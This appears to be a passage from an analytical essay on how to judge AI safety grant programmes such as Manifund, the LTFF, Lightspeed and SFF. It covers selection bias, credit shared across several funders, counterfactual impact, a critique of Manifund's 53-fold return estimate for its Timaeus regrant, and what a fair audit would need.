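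OpenAI discloses the least, though it asked each recipient for a short email every quarter and so may hold progress updates on all 50 projects. Outsiders have to rely on what recipients announce. The University of Oxford, for example, presented its award as a prestigious win, but few recipients publicize a grant that went badly.

Bergal and colleagues left 52 of the LTFF's 327 grantees out of their report at the grantees' request. Those grants totaled $1.41 million. Many other recipients appear only as "Anonymous", often funded to study or change careers, and some may not have wanted their employers to know. An auditor could still count all of these grantees without naming them.

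### Which results are easy to find

Successful recipients tend to leave more public evidence, such as papers, job titles and thank-you notes, than failed projects, which may leave only an outdated web page. Suppose a funder makes 100 grants and 20 succeed. If 18 of the successful recipients and 24 of the other 80 write accurate accounts of their grants, a reader will find 42 accounts, of which 18, or 43%, describe a success. The success rate will then look more than twice as high as the true 20%.

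Manifund's 2026 list of its best regrants is more selective still. Manifund used Claude's top five choices and its eighth, and doesn't explain why it skipped the sixth and seventh. An AI model can only rank grants on the information it has, so it will probably favour recipients who later became well known. The listed grants total about $741,000, or 14% of the $5.2 million that Manifund has had for regranting since 2023.

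Manifund defends this approach as "hits-based" giving, in which a few great successes can make up for many failures. This is a reasonable way to judge a programme only if the grants caused the successes, which a list of successes can't show.

Manifund has also published criticism of its own regrants. But Richardson picked three grants because they suited the programme poorly, not because of how they had turned out. One had paid for a publication that was two weeks old. So we can't use his review to identify the failures missing from the list of hits.

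The answer also depends on when someone checks. In early 2025, Hoogland wrote that Timaeus was on track to finish its study of memorisation by the end of March. In his final report, filed in August 2026, more than a year after the funded work had stopped, he said the team never published the study. Anyone who checked between those dates would have found only the optimistic update.

Funders also change their minds. In 2022 Zhang recommended that the LTFF give $200,000 to the founders of Manifold Markets. He felt shaky about the grant at first and then "really good" about it. By June 2023 Manifold was performing about as well as he had expected or slightly better, but he had grown more confused about the grant's value, partly because funding had fallen after FTX collapsed, so $200,000 could have done more elsewhere.

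### Several funders, one result

Five of the best-known recipients appear in more than one funder's records. The sums below come from different years, and the Manifund column includes private donations made through its site.

| Recipient | Manifund | Lightspeed | SFF | LTFF | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joseph Bloom | $51,400 | $52,000 | None found | $50,000 | None found |
| Neuronpedia | $2,500 | None found | Amount not given | Amount not given | OpenAI, AISTOF |
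| Timaeus | $144,650, then $80,680 | $29,400 | $426,000 | None found | Coefficient Giving, UK AISI |
| Apollo Research | $335,000 | $277,169 | $605,331, including a sister body | $80,103 to its future head, Marius Hobbhahn | Open Philanthropy |
| MATS | $190,000 | $282,300 for its London branch | $885,000 | $316,000 | None checked |

Bloom's case is the easiest to follow. The LTFF gave him $50,000 in February 2023 for six months of research, Manifund's donors paid for roughly the next six, and Lightspeed paid for six more. If all three funders claimed SAE Lens, adding up their successes would count it three times. Dividing the credit by money gives Abramovitch's $25,000 regrant about 16%. Dividing it by when the work was done gives Manifund's donors more, because Bloom switched to sparse autoencoders and wrote the first version of the code while they were funding him.

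Five other surnames in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's table match people whom the LTFF had paid for closely related work since the start of 2022: Filan (a podcast), Miles (an AI safety website), Carroll (singular learning theory), Dupuis (using language models for alignment research) and Thibodeau (alignment research). These are very probably the same people. Lightspeed may have kept them going, but the LTFF had funded them first.

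The grantmakers also have mixed funding histories. The LTFF paid Becker $27,248 in October 2022 for work on making civilisation more resilient, the year before Manifund gave him a budget. Manifund now describes him as having started as a regrantor and gone on to a job at METR, which measures what AI systems can do. In Manifund's review of 2023, Chen and his colleagues credit Manifold's existence to ACX Grants, a programme run by the blogger Scott Alexander, and say that an offer from a Future Fund regrantor began Manifold's first investment round. Counting the LTFF's $200,000, at least three funders can claim some credit for the company from which Manifund grew.

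The overlap between Lightspeed and SFF was deliberate. Lightspeed set its amounts first, and SFF's recommenders then used them when deciding how much more each applicant should get, to avoid accidentally overfunding anyone. If Lightspeed had given Timaeus nothing, SFF might well have paid the whole $455,400. For applicants to both rounds, a Lightspeed award may therefore have changed which funder paid, with little effect on the total they received.

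### Possible, earlier or better funded

People who say a grant "made a difference" can mean that without it the work would not have happened, that without it the work would have happened later, or that the grant helped the recipient raise more money. The evidence for these three claims differs a lot.

The claim that a grant made the work possible is the hardest to support. Becker's three recipients who would not otherwise have asked anyone for money are good evidence for it, though this is his own account. A fast grant can also be essential when there is a fixed deadline. The biosecurity team that Kleinwaks funded had to submit its proposal in October 2023, so money in November would have come too late. Kleinwaks could pay without waiting for another backer.

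Thomas Larsen, the LTFF manager who assessed Bloom, wrote down what he thought would happen without the grant, which more funders could do. He expected Bloom to look for money elsewhere and, if that failed, to apply for engineering jobs at AI safety organisations. Larsen encouraged him to apply anyway, but thought he probably wouldn't get a job because the competition was strong. DeepMind later turned Bloom down. But other funders soon gave him about $100,000, so finding money elsewhere was a realistic alternative.

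More of what Bloom did next can be credited to the $25,000 regrant than his long list of backers suggests. It came as his LTFF money was running out and the LTFF was putting on hold many grants it would normally have made. Lightspeed gave him nothing in its first tranche. There was no obvious replacement that month, though he might have found another way to continue.

A grant can also be essential to a researcher's work even if the field would have got the same result without it. Nabeshima credits Lightspeed with making Matryoshka SAEs possible, but another team published the same method a week later.

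Timaeus's second request to Manifund is a rare case that shows what happens when most of the money doesn't arrive. The team got 12% of what it asked for and gave up part of its plan. But another group built a backdoor detector like the one Timaeus had proposed, and SFF, Coefficient Giving and the UK's AI Security Institute paid for much of the team's other work. The field probably lost something because of the shortfall, but much less than the whole plan.

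There is better evidence that grants made work happen earlier. Hoogland told Richardson that the first regrant meant "we could start months earlier than we otherwise would have." He was grateful to Manifund and speaking for its publicity, but other records support his claim. The team's original Manifund proposal lists no other funding, Lightspeed gave the team nothing in the first tranche, and SFF's money came in the autumn. Without the regrant, the team would probably have waited from August until then for money.

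Manifund cites AI 2040, a forecast in which the leading AI company is only three months ahead of its rivals when it fully automates AI research. If that forecast is right, Manifund argues, helping a safety project start three months earlier is very valuable. This follows only if, when AI research is automated, the project is still three months ahead of where it would have been without the help. Timaeus was short of money again in early 2024, so it may have lost some of that time.

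Even if the lead lasted, the regrant would deserve credit for only part of Timaeus's work. The team had been working for about 34 months when Timaeus merged into Resolution in June 2026. If it would otherwise have started four months later and worked at the same pace, the regrant would account for roughly four of those months, or 12%.

The claim that the grants helped bring in later money rests mainly on recipients' impressions, such as Hoogland's belief that Manifund's public backing helped persuade SFF to give. Leech's survey is a clearer case, but it brought in only $5,000 from Open Philanthropy.

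An early grant can also discourage later funders. SFF reduced its own awards to account for Lightspeed's, and a commenter on Manifund's post recalled an SFF grantmaker saying they were less likely to fund something if they expected Coefficient Giving to fund it. A researcher with one generous backer may therefore find it harder to convince a second funder that they need the money, even if the first grant helps show the quality of their work.

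### Did $143,000 become $7.6 million?

Manifund's boldest claim for its programme treats Timaeus as if it were a start-up, and uses the money it raised as a substitute for a share price. Manifund assigns 20% of Resolution's $160 million to Timaeus and divides by what Timaeus raised in 2023:

(0.2 × $160,000,000) / $599,700 ≈ 53

At that rate, the regrantors' $143,000 would now be worth $7.6 million, which is more than Manifund's entire regranting budget to date.

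Manifund's stated assumptions are that all the donations in a year count as one funding round and that Timaeus would have sold the same share of itself every year. The second assumption causes a problem.

Suppose the share is 20%. In 2023 donors would have paid $599,700 for 20% of Timaeus, so the whole would have been worth about $3 million. The regrantors' $143,000 would have bought 4.8% of it. In 2026, 20% costs $32 million, so the whole is worth $160 million (which is also the size of Resolution's grant, by coincidence). Manifund's figure of $7.6 million is 4.8% of that.

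But a start-up usually raises money by creating new shares, which reduces everyone else's percentage of the company. If Timaeus had sold a fifth of itself this way in each of 2024, 2025 and 2026, the regrantors' holding would have shrunk from 4.8% to 3.8%, then 3.1%, then 2.4%, and would have been worth $3.9 million at the end. Manifund's calculation works only if the new donors bought all their shares from other shareholders, such as the founders.

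The table shows how the result changes with this and other assumptions.

| Assumption | Return | Value of $143,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Manifund's estimate | 53-fold | $7.6 million |
| Count only the guaranteed $108 million | 36-fold | $5.2 million |
| Three later rounds each shrink early holdings by 20% | 27-fold | $3.9 million |
| Both of these changes | 18-fold | $2.6 million |
| Give Timaeus four sevenths of the credit for Resolution | 152-fold | $21.8 million |
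| Adjust for the growth of Coefficient Giving's budget | 9-fold | $1.3 million |

Counting only the $108 million that Resolution gives as its base amount makes the regrant worth almost exactly the $5.2 million that Manifund has had for regranting, so it would no longer "more than pay back" the budget. Allowing for dilution too, it would repay about half the budget.

The answer depends heavily on the 20% share, which is a judgement. Manifund could have chosen a much higher figure, since four of the seven founders named by Resolution came from Timaeus. It chose a low one because Geoffrey Irving might deserve much of the credit. The funder's own account supports that caution. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes the grant as support for a new organisation led by Irving and does not mention Timaeus. At full value, Timaeus needs about 14%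 of the credit without dilution, or about 27% with it, for the regrant to repay Manifund's budget.

Part of the growth also has nothing to do with Timaeus. In 2024 Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and training people for the field, and it expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. That is about a sixfold rise in two years, so a typical organisation might have raised far more in 2026 even if its work had not improved. Investors allow for this by comparing a share's return with the whole market's. Dividing 53 by six makes a similar correction and leaves a return of about ninefold. The correction is rough because the funding figures start a year after the regrant, but ninefold would still be an excellent return.

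The more serious objection is that all these figures measure money raised. Resolution will spend its grant on salaries and computing, so the $160 million is the cost of future research. Its founders say every one of their research bets could fail. If they had found a way to do the same work for $16 million, the world would be better off, but Manifund's formula would give a return of only about fivefold.

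A share price also combines the views of many buyers and sellers who risk their own money, while Resolution's $160 million reflects the judgement of one foundation, Coefficient Giving, its only funder so far. The foundation has good reason to think carefully about such a large grant, but its opinion of a research plan is still a forecast.

The measure also has trouble distinguishing projects that needed a regrantor from projects that didn't. Judged by later fundraising, Aschenbrenner's $200,000 grant to Epoch AI looks like a success, because Epoch recently won a $68 million renewal from Coefficient Giving, more than double its support over the previous four years. But Richardson had listed the grant as a poor fit, partly because Epoch already had plenty of money. If regrantors' budgets depended on this kind of measure, they would have a reason to back projects they expected Coefficient Giving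 to fund anyway.

Manifund still has a reasonable case for using the measure. Donors often judge a fund by whether it has supported organisations they admire, such as MATS, and pay little attention to when. Manifund thinks the first donation to MATS was worth orders of magnitude more than an extra donation today. A measure based on later fundraising gives early donors more credit than late ones. It also produces a figure while the research is still under way, which could help Manifund decide whose budget to increase.

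It would also give donors a reason to stop waiting for one another. One commenter proposed a simpler version, in which a large funder that likes a project repays the small funder who backed it first. If a small fund gave $50,000 and Coefficient Giving later gave $500,000, the first $50,000 of the larger grant would go back to the small fund. That would reward small funders for moving quickly without putting a price on the organisation. It would still encourage them to guess what the large funder likes, but if they guessed right, the researchers would start sooner and the small funders could use their money again.

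### What a fair audit would need

An auditor would start by listing every award, including uncollected awards and those that funders normally keep anonymous, and record when the money arrived and who else was funding the recipient. Without the other funders' names, three grants to Bloom would look like three separate successes.

The auditor would then check every recipient at the same times, perhaps one year and three years after payment. Otherwise a funder could report its successes once they became famous and put off reporting on the rest. Reviewers would judge the quality of the work without knowing who had received a grant or who had raised money since.

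The hardest part is finding a fair comparison. Rejected applicants are weaker on average, or the evaluators were wasting their time, so comparing everyone who got money with everyone who didn't would flatter the funder. A better comparison would use people who missed out for reasons unrelated to their ability. Several such groups exist:

- Manifund refused two grants in December 2023 only because its regrantors had recommended more than the pool held.
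- In mid-2023, the LTFF put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that met its standard.
- Lightspeed gave 27 applicants nothing in its first tranche. It paid 24 of them later (the other three already had larger speculation grants), so an auditor could look for the effects of the delay.

Unfunded applicants to ACX Grants could supply another comparison group. In Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), Alexander reports that he received 654 applications and funded 42. He says many of the others had great ideas that he couldn't fund because of conflicts of interest, too little money or too little time to evaluate them properly.

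Suppose an auditor found that 60% of recipients were still working on AI safety after three years, compared with 45% of similar applicants who were not funded. The best estimate would be that the grants kept 15 of every 100 recipients in the field, and that another 45 would have stayed anyway.

Small programmes could not measure such a difference reliably. With 20 people in each group, about the number of technical research awards in Lightspeed's round, the margin of error would be around 31 percentage points either way, so a gap of 15 points could easily be due to chance. An auditor would need about 190 people in each group to cut the margin to 10 points. The LTFF made enough grants for that, but Manifund and Lightspeed would probably have to combine their records with other funders'.

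Rare successes are even harder to assess. If one grant in 50 leads to something as large as Resolution, a programme with 95 awards would produce about two on average, but could easily produce none or four by luck. An audit could show whether an ordinary grant helps people stay in the field and publish good work, but even a careful one couldn't settle whether a programme is unusually good at finding rare successes. Manifund's supporters could fairly object if donors judged it only on its average grant.

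Of the funders compared here, the LTFF has come closest to publishing such an audit. Bergal and colleagues give acceptance rates, list most of the awards, and include a few second thoughts and at least one prediction of what a recipient would do without a grant. They don't track every recipient up to a fixed date or report what happened to rejected applicants.

Habryka may be in the best position to investigate this further. Lightcone ran Lightspeed and could still contact its roughly 600 applicants, more than three years after the round. It is also due to answer the first applicants to Lightcone Commons by about 22 October 2026. If it chose the follow-up dates and measures of success before sending those answers, nobody could later choose them to suit the results.
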